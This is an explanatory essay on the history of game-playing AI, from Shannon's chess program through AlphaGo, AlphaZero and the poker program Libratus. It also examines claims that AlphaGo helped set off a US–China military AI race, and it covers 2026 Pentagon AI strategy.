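# How game-playing AI became part of a military contest between states

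## The story in outline and the terms it needs

Game-playing AI means programs that choose moves in a game with fixed rules and a score, such as chess, Go, poker or the video game StarCraft. Computer scientists have written such programs since the 1950s because winning or losing a game is a clear test of a machine's ability. Over the past decade, the governments of China and the United States have come to treat AI as a source of military power, and many accounts of this change begin with a board game.

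The board game is Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround each other's stones. Between 9 and 15 March 2016, in a hotel in Seoul, the program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles, and won four. DeepMind, a British company that Google had bought two years earlier, made the program. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis puts the audience at over 200 million. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee gives more than 280 million for China alone. These figures are hard to reconcile, but either would be an enormous audience.

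Almost ten years later, on 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary (titled Secretary of War by the Trump administration), signed a six-page memorandum, the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Department of War, 2026). It calls military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and concludes that "speed wins". The phrase "AI arms race" appears once, in a paragraph about making software parts easy to replace. Hegseth was blunter in a speech three days later. Asianet Newsable's *US to become 'AI-first' warfighting force to ensure military lead* quotes him as saying that America had been running a "peacetime science fair" while its adversaries ran a "wartime arms race".

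The memorandum does not mention Go, AlphaGo or DeepMind, nor does it mention China by name. Its closest reference to a game is the name of a simulation project, Ender's Foundry. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that the name refers to Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*, in which a boy commands a real war while believing he is in training.

Did the match lead to the memorandum, and if so, how? In Hassabis's account, AlphaGo led to work on predicting the shapes of proteins, which won him a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024, and then to work on mathematics and weather forecasting. He doesn't mention armed forces. When he met Lee Sedol again in Seoul in April 2026, he called the place "the center of where it all started" and talked about curing diseases, according to The Korea Times' *DeepMind chief reunites with legendary Go player 10 years after historic match* (2026). But the match also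 had a military sequel, which began soon afterwards. In *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017), Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese armed forces (the People's Liberation Army, or PLA), wrote that the PLA's thinking about AI had been "influenced not by a war but by a game".

### Dates from 1950 to 2026

- March 1950: Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories publishes *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*.
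- 1950s: Arthur Samuel writes a checkers program that improves by playing against itself.
- May 1997: IBM's Deep Blue beats the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov.
- 2014: Google buys DeepMind.
- March 2016: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul.
- April 2017: The Pentagon sets up Project Maven, to pick out people and objects in drone video.
- May 2017: AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in Wuzhen, China.
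- July 2017: China's central government publishes a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.
- December 2018: DeepMind publishes AlphaZero, one program that teaches itself chess, shogi and Go.
- February 2019: The Department of Defense announces an AI strategy in *DOD Unveils Its Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a day after a White House order on AI.
- October 2022: The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China.
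- January 2026: Hegseth orders an "AI-first" force and calls military AI a race.
- September 2026: Hegseth proposes an Autonomous Warfare Command for drones and robots.

Game-playing AI was linked to military uses early. Shannon hoped that a chess program would open the way to more important problems, and his examples included machines for translating languages, "making strategic decisions in simplified military operations" and orchestrating a melody. The new Autonomous Warfare Command is still a plan. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A command of that rank needs authority from Congress.

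The order of events doesn't show what caused what, but it does rule out some explanations. The Pentagon set up Project Maven a month before Ke Jie lost and nearly three months before China published its plan, so Maven cannot have been a response to either. It could have been a response to Lee Sedol's defeat the year before, or to something unrelated to Go.

### What a game is, and how a program learns one

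In computer science, a game has players, a starting position, a set of legal moves in every position, and an end at which each player receives a number. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) calls this number a utility, though in ordinary speech it is the score. In noughts and crosses, for example, two players move by marking an empty square, and the game ends when one has three in a row or the board is full. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1, and a draw gives both 0.

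Those numbers always add up to zero, so noughts and crosses is a zero-sum game, in which one side can gain only what the other loses. Chess, Go and two-player poker are zero-sum too, so a program that has played only Go has never encountered a situation in which both sides lose. That can happen in the prisoner's dilemma, which is not zero-sum. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a version in which two prisoners who both lie serve two years each, and two who both confess serve seven years each. If only one confesses, he serves one year and the liar serves eight. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both serve seven years when they could have served two.

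A game with exact rules can still be hard. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical chess position and 40 moves a side, which gives about 10<sup>120</sup> possible lines of play. A machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. No machine has calculated every line from the opening position, so Fortune (2016) was wrong when its report on the last game in Seoul said that earlier machines won at chess by "simply calculating all possible moves".

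So a program has to judge positions that it cannot play out to the end. Shannon suggested adding up the pieces, counting 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. Those numbers are weights, which he took from chess players' rules of thumb. A neural network also judges a position by multiplying and adding, but it has thousands or billions of weights. They are arranged in layers, and the results of each layer pass through a simple threshold before they feed the next. The weights are set by training instead of by hand. Suppose the network receives a position from a finished game that White won, and it estimates White's chances at 0.3. Training then nudges every weight in the direction that would have raised that estimate. After millions of such nudges, the estimates become useful for positions that were never in the training set. The same method can be used outside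 games. For example, a network given the pixels of an aerial photograph can estimate the chance that the picture shows a truck.

Those nudges depend on examples with a known answer. In reinforcement learning, the program produces its own examples by trial and error. It observes a state, acts, receives a reward, which is a number, and adjusts its choices to increase its total reward. Zhang and colleagues define the total as r<sub>0</sub> + γr<sub>1</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>r<sub>2</sub> and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that usually makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a win worth 1 three steps ahead counts for 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.73.

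A program learning noughts and crosses begins by marking squares at random. Whenever it wins, the training procedure makes every move it played in that game, good or poor, slightly more likely next time. Good moves appear in more of the wins, so over thousands of games the program plays them more often and the poor ones less. The programmers decide what earns the reward, and training makes the program better at earning exactly that. AlphaGo's designers rewarded all wins equally, whatever the margin, so it would choose a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 per cent chance of winning by twenty.

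In self-play, a program learns by playing against a copy of itself or one of its earlier versions. The opponent is therefore seldom much stronger or weaker than the program, and only computing power limits the number of games. Samuel's checkers program used self-play in the 1950s. AlphaGo learned from human games first and then played against itself.

In self-play, each version of a program can beat the one before it without getting any better overall. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that always plays rock loses to a copy that has learned to play paper. The next copy learns scissors, and the one after that goes back to rock. Training against a mixture of old versions helps. Self-play also requires rules exact enough for a computer to run the whole game over and over without people.

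### Hidden information, wargames and weapons

Zhang and colleagues describe a game as having perfect information when one player moves at a time and everybody knows the current position and the moves that led to it. Go is an example, since both players see every stone. Texas Hold'em poker has imperfect information because players cannot see each other's cards, so they have to reason from probabilities, bluff, and interpret each other's bets. AlphaZero mastered three board games with a single algorithm, but Schmid and colleagues point out that it could not play poker, where players' own actions can reveal their cards. Shannon had already drawn the distinction in 1950, when he contrasted chess with Kriegspiel (German for "war game"), a variant in which neither player sees the other's pieces.

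A military wargame is a rule-based rehearsal of a conflict, played by people, programs or both to train officers or test a plan. For example, two teams of officers might sit in separate rooms, one with orders to get supplies to an island and the other with orders to stop the ships. Each turn stands for a day. Both teams give their moves to an umpire, who uses dice or a computer model to decide which ships get through and tells each team only what its own scouts would have seen. Like poker, the game has players, moves and hidden information, but it is harder to score, because it may be unclear who won if the supplies arrive but half the fleet is sunk.

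Two kinds of real military system recur in arguments about AI and war. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. An example would be a drone that circles over the front, recognises a tank and dives into it. A decision-support system sorts information and recommends targets or plans, but leaves the formal decision to a person. An American example is the Maven Smart System, which displays information for commanders on a digital map. Every US regional command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

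In practice the two can be close. An officer who has ten minutes to approve forty recommended targets still formally makes the decision. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the US military's working definition of an autonomous weapon is too narrow because it covers the weapon that strikes but not the software that selects the target. In Hegseth's memorandum, a single project, Agent Network, covers everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to hitting it.

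### Three claims in one story

People who tell the common story about AlphaGo and the arms race treat three claims as one, though the claims need different evidence. The strategic-studies scholar James Johnson (June 2018) gave most of the story in *China and the US are Racing to Develop AI Weapons*: AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion, China had its "Sputnik moment" (a reference to the Soviet satellite of 1957 and the American space programme that followed), and the result was a new front in an "increasingly worrisome arms race". The rest of the story is Kania's expectation that engineers would apply AlphaGo's techniques to "new contexts and challenges".

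One claim is that without AlphaGo, China's government would have backed AI later, less heavily or not at all. Kai-Fu Lee comes close to this when he says that AlphaGo's victories "turned into" China's Sputnik moment, and he notes that the national plan appeared less than two months after Ke Jie's last game against AlphaGo. A Hoover Institution essay is more cautious, saying that worry about AlphaGo catalysed state support only "to some extent". The writers also disagree about which match had this effect. Johnson means Ke Jie's defeat in 2017, while Kania and the Hoover essay date the effect to 2016, when AlphaGo beat a South Korean player. Judging the claim requires knowing what Chinese officials had planned before March 2016 and what they changed afterwards.

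Another claim is that games supplied the methods, so that the techniques behind AlphaGo now run inside military systems. Checking this means looking at how particular systems work. A machine pilot may have learned by self-play, while a program that finds vehicles in drone video may rely entirely on image recognition methods that didn't come from Go. A government alarmed by a Go program could also spend the money on something unrelated.

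The remaining claim is that all this has produced an arms race, meaning that two or more states are building up military power unusually fast in response to one another. Hegseth's choice of words is good evidence of what he wants his department to believe, but much weaker evidence of what China is doing or why. Some analysts reject even the milder word "race". *The Great AI Game*, Johannes Späth's 2026 paper for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, is subtitled "The Race That Isn't One".

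Any of the three claims could be true while the others are false. For example, states might have entered an AI arms race even if nobody had taught a computer to play Go. The next sections examine each claim in turn, starting well before AlphaGo with the old idea that war is a kind of game.

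## War as a game, from wargames to computer chess

Around 1950, people who studied war professionally used the word "game" for an exercise, a branch of mathematics and a test for computers. The exercise was by far the oldest of the three. In 1824 Georg von Reisswitz, a Prussian lieutenant, showed his army's chief of staff a wargame played with blocks on a map, and the army adopted it for training officers. A wargame like this can be useful even if nobody wins. The US Naval War College played out a war with Japan many times in the 1920s and 1930s. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the real war, said afterwards that only the suicide pilots had come as a surprise.

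Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. The mathematician John von Neumann proved its first major theorem in 1928. By the late 1940s, researchers were applying game theory to duels between fighters and bombers, according to *A Checkered Past* (2019), an Oxford thesis on early game-playing programs. Some worked at Princeton and others at RAND, a think tank the US Air Force set up after the Second World War.

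Suppose a bomber can fly north or south, and a single fighter can guard only one route. The bomber always gets through on the unguarded route. If it meets the fighter in the south it never gets through, but cloud in the north gives it an even chance there. If the bomber always flies north, the fighter will soon guard that route and stop half the raids. Now suppose the crew rolls a die before each raid and flies north on any number from 1 to 4. Against a fighter in the north, the bomber gets through on ⅔ × ½ + ⅓ × 1 = ⅔ of its raids. Against a fighter in the south, it gets through on ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 0 = ⅔. The fighter cannot lower this rate, but it can keep the bomber from exceeding it by guarding the north two-thirds of the time. Von Neumann proved that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value like this, which one side can guarantee on average and the other can prevent it from exceeding.

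Allen Newell, an American researcher, worked on all three kinds of game. He worked on game theory at Princeton, then moved to RAND, where he and his colleagues studied how people and machines worked together in a full-scale mock-up of an air-defence station. By 1958 he had helped write a chess program.

### Shannon's chess machine

Shannon thought chess a good place to start because its rules and goal are exact, it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard, and people generally agree that playing it well takes thought. He listed eight uses for the methods. Military decisions came sixth, and several of the others, such as designing electrical filters and routing calls, were the business of the telephone laboratory that employed him. In *A Chess-Playing Machine* (Shannon, 1950), a version for general readers published a month earlier, he suggested that computers might help to regulate air traffic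 and listed no military use.

The main method in both papers is minimax. The program, playing White, lists its legal moves and Black's replies to each, then scores every resulting position, with higher numbers better for White. It assumes Black will always choose the reply with the lowest score, so it picks the move whose lowest score is highest. In Shannon's example, White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and the lowest scores are +1, −7 and −6. The other numbers in this table are only illustrations.

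| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| B | +9 | −7 | +2 | −7 |
| C | 0 | −6 | +5 | −6 |

A program that chose the move with the highest possible score would choose B, because it could lead to +9, the value of a queen. Black would then play the second reply, leaving White seven points behind. Minimax chooses A, which leaves White at least one point ahead whatever Black does.

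The program can reach that answer by scoring only six of the nine positions. Once it has scored A at +1, it can drop B when it reaches the −7, and it can drop C after the first reply, because that reply's score of 0 already makes C worse than A. Programmers call this shortcut alpha-beta pruning, and the Computer History Museum's *The Minimax Algorithm and Alpha-Beta Pruning* describes its combination with minimax as the best approach to programming chess.

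A chess program has to rely on estimates because there are too many lines of play to follow each one to a win, a loss or a draw. Shannon put the number at 10<sup>120</sup>, based on 30 × 30, or roughly 1,000, possibilities for each move and reply, and forty such pairs in a game. He put the number of positions far lower, at about 10<sup>43</sup>, but a dictionary giving the right move for each would be just as impossible.

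So the machine has to stop after a few moves and estimate who is ahead, and it can stop at a bad moment. If White has just taken Black's queen, a program that counts the pieces puts White a queen ahead, even though Black is about to take White's queen. Human masters need to search very little. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked masters to think aloud as they chose a move, and Shannon reports that one of them considered only 44 positions. Shannon wanted programs to be selective in the same way.

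### Who paid for early AI

*A Checkered Past* claims that governments invested in the scientists who worked on chess and draughts because they expected military innovations in return. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of American support for computing, gives a more mixed picture. The 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that launched AI as a field had a $7,500 grant from the Rockefeller Foundation, and companies paid for their own staff to attend. At least seven of the twenty participants had written a program to play chess, draughts or noughts and crosses.

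Military funding came through RAND. Herbert Simon, an expert on human decision-making who consulted there, met Allen Newell, and with the RAND programmer Cliff Shaw they wrote Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. The Air Force paid for almost all of the work and for the computer they used for much of it. In 1958 the three produced a chess program, NSS, which used rules of thumb to reduce the number of moves it had to search. They saw chess as one of several examples of problem-solving.

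The nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos also had a chess program, which played on a six-by-six board without bishops and took about twelve minutes per move. The programmers had heard that a computer in Moscow could play chess, and *A Checkered Past* speculates that this motivated them. The reason they gave was that watching a machine play might show how the brain organises thought.

Military funding grew much larger after 1962, when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later renamed DARPA) opened an office for computing. Its first head, J. C. R. Licklider, argued that AI was a key to better command and control, the systems through which commanders receive reports and send orders, but he did not hold projects closely to that military purpose. One project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI with few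 specific objectives. The National Research Council found that for the first ten to fifteen years, leading researchers felt essentially free from having to produce immediate applications. ARPA and the National Institutes of Health also helped to pay for Newell and Simon's *An Example of Human Chess Play in Light of Chess Playing Programs* (1964).

The armed forces paid for much of the field in which chess programs developed, but there is little evidence that they did so because they expected chess to produce weapons. Some of the record remains secret, including what Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program at IBM, did in his part-time work for the National Security Agency.

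Researchers had less freedom after 1969. During the Vietnam War, Congress restricted the Pentagon to research of "direct and apparent" use to a military function, and ARPA's managers began to ask for results.

### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

In October 1983 the agency, by now called DARPA, published *Strategic Computing*, the most openly military AI plan the United States had yet produced. The plan proposed to spend about $600 million over five years on "machine intelligence". It promised the Army a vehicle that drove itself, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots, and the Navy a system for managing a carrier group's battles. The Navy's system came closest to Shannon's machine for military decisions, because it was meant to estimate the enemy's forces, generate options for a strike, simulate each one and explain its advice.

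The targets were far beyond the technology of the day. The Army's vehicle was supposed to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, choosing its own route and avoiding obstacles. The planners thought this would take an expert system, a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. It would have to apply 7,000 rules a second, while existing systems managed between 50 and 100.

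The money came in 1983 partly because Japan had recently begun its Fifth Generation project, a state programme to build computers that could reason, and members of Congress feared that America would lose its lead in a technology on which its weapons depended. *Strategic Computing* (Roland, 2002), a history of the American programme, also cites President Reagan's military build-up and the ambitions of two officials. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to strengthen computer research in general and let the uses emerge. His director, Robert Cooper, wanted military products that he could sell to Congress, and he had the plan rewritten while Kahn was in hospital. Roland calls the result a proposal to fund computer researchers that "reads like a manifesto to transform the military". The military goals were real, but they were also a way to win funding for the research.

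Over ten years DARPA spent an extra $1 billion and did not achieve machine intelligence. It cancelled the Army's vehicle because computer vision was not good enough. It also cancelled the pilot's assistant, though parts of that proved useful. The Navy got two working planning systems. A program called DART, which planned the loading of military transport, did so well in the 1991 Gulf War that some people said it had repaid everything the programme had spent on AI. Roland reports this claim without giving a calculation to support it.

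America's lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the decade. Strategic Computing may deserve some of the credit, but some of its own supporters thought the Japanese had been heading in the wrong direction anyway. Board games played no part in this episode. Japan's programme had helped to bring in a great deal of money for American military AI, and Japan turned out to be a weaker rival than it had looked.

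### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997 with two wins, one loss and three draws, after losing to him the year before. It examined about 200 million positions a second on chips IBM's engineers had designed only for chess, while Kasparov could consider perhaps two. At that speed it could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes, enough to look seven single moves ahead if each turn offers 30 legal moves (30<sup>7</sup> is about 22 billion). Alpha-beta pruning can at best roughly double that depth, so the search still stopped far short of the end of the game. Deep Blue therefore relied on a much more elaborate version of Shannon's scoring formula, which chess masters had helped to tune.

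Fast chess chips were poorly suited to the other problems Shannon had in mind. John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, complained in 1997 that the field had behaved like geneticists who spent their careers breeding fruit flies for racing. Deep Blue's match against Garry Kasparov that year was front-page news across America, but the Pentagon did not respond with another programme like Strategic Computing. The machine could only play chess, so governments had no obvious reason to fear it.

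### How far war resembles chess

Anyone who expects a chess-playing method to work in war assumes that there are two players who know the rules, can see the position, agree on what counts as winning, and can easily play again. Each of these assumptions has failed in real wars.

DARPA's 1983 plan describes how a new tactic defeated military software in a recent, unnamed conflict. One side had a computer-controlled radar that was supposed to follow aircraft through any manoeuvre. The other side, which owned the same radar, sent in aircraft in groups of four that split up in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the midpoint between them until it had lost all four. Programmers at home needed several days to write and deliver a correction. Chess programs don't have this problem, because an opponent can't change how the pieces move.

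At Midway in June 1942, Admiral Nagumo sent about half of his aircraft to bomb the island without knowing that three American carriers were within reach of his own. The Americans knew roughly where to look for him because their codebreakers had been reading Japanese signals. Japan lost four carriers. Both commanders made decisions without seeing the whole position, and much of the American advantage came from seeing more of it.

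The score can be just as unclear. Britain lost 14 ships and more than 6,000 men at Jutland in 1916, and Germany lost 11 ships and about 2,500 men. Both governments claimed victory. The Germans had sunk more ships, but the British blockade of Germany, which the British fleet was there to protect, continued. A program would have learned to aim for the German result if it were rewarded for sinking ships, and for the British result if it were rewarded for keeping the sea lanes closed.

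Unlike chess, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 involved more than two players and was not zero-sum. Fidel Castro had his own aims and urged Moscow to consider a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded, and Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval. A nuclear war would have been a disaster for both superpowers. They ended the crisis with a bargain, for which chess has no equivalent move. The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, and the United States promised not to invade and quietly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey.

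War is hard to practise. The Allies rehearsed the Normandy landings on the English coast in April 1944, and German torpedo boats attacked one rehearsal, killing more than 600 Americans. The landing itself could happen only once. A chess program can lose a million games, and the only cost is electricity. Simulated battles are also cheap, but someone must first write the rules and may leave out the tactic that matters, as the radar's designers did.

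The objection that war is closer to poker than to chess is almost as old as computer chess. Von Neumann told the mathematician Jacob Bronowski that chess was a form of computation, and that real life consisted of bluffing and guessing what the other man thinks you mean to do. Oskar Morgenstern, who wrote the founding book of game theory with him, argued in 1961 that the Cold War was a poker game. Poker does hide part of the position from each player, and bluffing works much like the bomber crew's die. But the rules are still fixed, chips still measure who is winning, and it is easy to play another hand. Programs now beat professionals at poker, but that hasn't solved the problems of Jutland and Cuba.

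Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, thought in 1961 that war could be mechanised to some degree, as checkers had been. But he objected to using minimax, a strategy that assumes a perfect opponent. *A Checkered Past* quotes his view that in war it would usually lead to "indecisive action", because a commander who followed it would miss the real enemy's mistakes. Wiener thought generals won by knowing their particular opponent.

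Some small parts of war fit the premises of a game fairly well. In combat between a fighter and a bomber, there are two sides, the physics of flight is known, and the result is usually clear. The comparison is much weaker for a campaign, and weaker still for a crisis between governments.

The American armed forces' interest in AI never depended on the comparison between war and games being sound. DARPA's planners used the story of the radar to argue for more spending, because it showed that the services needed machines that could adapt. The Air Force was paying for AI research by 1956, 41 years before Deep Blue's victory and 60 years before AlphaGo's. A famous match therefore cannot have started the US military's interest in AI, though one could have made that interest more urgent or started it in another country.

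## Self-play and how programs came to beat the best human players

Deep Blue's method did not work for Go. A Go player chooses from about 250 legal moves a turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 80. All the stones are alike, so a program can't tell who is ahead by counting them, the way Shannon's machine did with queens and pawns. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, no scientist found rules of thumb that worked for Go, so programs had to learn from examples. Until 2015 the best Go programs played like strong amateurs.

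### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo used two kinds of neural network, both of which took the board position as input. A policy network gave each legal move a probability, which reduced the number of moves the program had to consider. A value network gave a single number estimating who would win, so the program did not have to play every line of play to the end.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind trained its neural networks. The policy network first learned to predict human players' moves from 30 million positions in games played on an internet server. It predicted the next move correctly in 57 per cent of positions it hadn't seen, compared with 44 per cent for the best result from any other group at the time.

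In the next stage, self-play, a copy of the policy network trained against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80 per cent of their games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program.

The value network needed positions with known winners, but human games were poor training material. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same winner, so the network memorised the games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then had the improved policy network play itself, which supplied enough games to take 30 million positions, each from a different game. This set was no larger than the one from the human games, but the errors were now nearly equal, at 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new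 ones.

During a match, AlphaGo combines the networks with a tree search. It runs many simulations, each of which starts from the present position and works down through possible replies. At every step, the simulation takes the move with the highest score on this formula:

Q + c × P × √T ÷ (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and T is the total number of tries for all moves in that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. Everything after the plus sign is a bonus that starts high for likely moves and shrinks as the search tries them.

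Suppose there are only two candidate moves, c is 1, and the search has run 100 simulations, so √T is 10.

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Average result so far (Q) | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Policy network's probability (P) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Times tried (N) | 80 | 20 |
| Bonus | 0.6 × 10 ÷ 81 = 0.074 | 0.4 × 10 ÷ 21 = 0.190 |
| Total | 0.374 | 0.390 |

Move A has the better record, but the search tries B next because B has been simulated fewer times. If that simulation goes badly and pulls B's average down to 0.18, B's total falls to about 0.363 and the search returns to A. If it goes well and lifts the average to 0.22, B's total rises to about 0.403 and the search stays with B.

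When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, AlphaGo evaluates it in two ways and takes the average. The value network estimates the outcome, and a cruder policy, which needs only two millionths of a second per move, plays the game to the end. If the network's estimate is +0.4 and the quick game ends in a loss (−1), the position counts as −0.3. AlphaGo includes that result in the averages for the moves that led there. When time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often.

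In the finished program, the policy network trained to imitate people worked better inside the search than the stronger network trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves, while self-play had trained the other network to choose a single best move.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, becoming the first program to beat a professional on a full board without a handicap. It examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had, so it was closer to the selective search that Shannon had wanted. Five months later, in the second game in Seoul, it played a 37th move so odd that professional commentators took it for a mistake. Hassabis calls the move decisive, because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed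 it. The search can choose such a move because, although the formula gives a move that few people would play only a small bonus at first, the move's average rises if its early simulations go well, and the search then returns to it.

### What AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero left out

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned only by self-play, without any human games. Unlike earlier versions, it did not play quick games to the end to evaluate positions, and it used a single network both to suggest moves (policy) and to predict the winner (value). It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol.

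AlphaZero, which DeepMind first described in a preprint two months later, dropped most of what was particular to Go. AlphaGo Zero had relied on a Go position meaning the same when rotated or reflected, which isn't true in chess because pawns move only forward. It had also replaced its best player only when a new version won at least 55 per cent of their test games, while AlphaZero kept updating one network. DeepMind used nearly the same settings for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and trained a separate copy for each.

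Both programs train the network on the results of the search. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 20 per cent, and the search then spends 400 of its 800 simulations on that move. Training pushes the network's figure from 20 towards 50 per cent, because the search's figure takes into account the moves that could follow. The next search starts with better probabilities and so produces better figures for training the network.

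*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports three 100-game matches that AlphaZero played at one minute a move. Its opponents were the champion programs Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi, and in Go a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost | AlphaZero's training games |
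|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 44 million |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 24 million |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | 60 | – | 40 | 21 million |

Training for chess took nine hours, but it used 5,000 of Google's own AI chips to produce the games. In play, AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. The result mattered more for the use of one method for three games than for the scores. Unlike Deep Blue's engineers, AlphaZero's designers had to supply only the rules of a game. The rules had to be exact, because the search used them to work out what each move would lead to.

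Results like these measure average strength and don't rule out particular weaknesses. Researchers later found such weaknesses in superhuman Go programs and used them to win. In all three games, both players can also see the whole position.

### Why hidden cards need another method

A chess or Go program can aim for the move that leads to the best position. This doesn't work in poker, because the value of a bet depends on how often the player would make the same bet with other cards.

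Suppose the pot holds $100, and a player who has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one bets another $100. An opponent who calls will win $200 if the bet is a bluff and lose $100 if it isn't. If exactly a third of such bets are bluffs, calling breaks even on average, since ⅓ × $200 equals ⅔ × $100. The opponent can profit by always calling if the player bluffs more often than that, and can fold every time if the player bluffs less often, which reduces what the good hands earn. So the value of a bluff can't be calculated without knowing how often the player bluffs.

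Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018), add that a program can't solve one part of such a game in isolation, since the best play in one situation can depend on what the player would have done in situations that never arose. The program needs a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the player the value that von Neumann proved exists, as the die did for the bomber crew.

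Regret matching is a way to find a strategy through repeated play. After each round, the program works out how much better or worse it would have done with each other option, and adds the differences to running totals called regrets. In the next round, it chooses each option with probability proportional to its regret, giving no weight to options whose regret is zero or less. *Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) works through three illustrative rounds of rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

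| Round | Program | Opponent | Regrets for rock, paper, scissors | Next probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, ⅓, ⅔ |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | 1, 3, 2 | ⅙, ½, ⅓ |
| 3 | Rock | Scissors | 1, 1, 1 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |

In the first round the program plays rock and loses to paper. Paper would have drawn, which is 1 better, and scissors would have won, which is 2 better, so their totals go up by 1 and 2. In the second round the program plays scissors and loses to rock, so rock's total goes up by 1 and paper's by 2. In the third round the program plays rock and beats scissors. Paper would have lost, which is 2 worse, and scissors would have drawn, which is 1 worse, so their totals come down to 1 each.

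Equal probabilities are the equilibrium in this game, but the program reaches them in round three only because the example is a tidy one. In a longer run, the probabilities keep swinging. But Nebel and Mattmüller state in *Game Theory* that if both players use regret matching in a zero-sum game, the averages of their strategies over all rounds converge to an equilibrium. By keeping the average, a programmer avoids the endless circling that can occur in plain self-play.

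Players make many decisions in each hand of poker. In 2007 Martin Zinkevich and colleagues at the University of Alberta introduced counterfactual regret minimisation, a form of the method for games with a sequence of decisions. They used it to solve simplified poker games with up to 10<sup>12</sup> states. Two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, in which players may bet any amount they have, has 10<sup>161</sup> decision points.

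### Libratus and Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus therefore began with a smaller version of the game. It treated a bet of $101 as a bet of $100, and grouped similar hands in the later rounds of betting. It played this smaller game against itself to compute a strategy that its designers called the blueprint. When a real hand reached its later stages, Libratus solved the rest of the hand again in finer detail and checked that the new solution still fitted the blueprint. A third part of the program filled in gaps in the blueprint, guided by the bets that opponents had made.

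In January 2017 Libratus played four leading poker professionals in Pittsburgh for 20 days and 120,000 hands. Carnegie Mellon University, where its designers worked, reports that it won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. The big blind, the larger of the compulsory bets that start each hand, was $100, so Libratus won $14.70 a hand, or about $1.8 million in chips over the match. It also beat each of the four individually.

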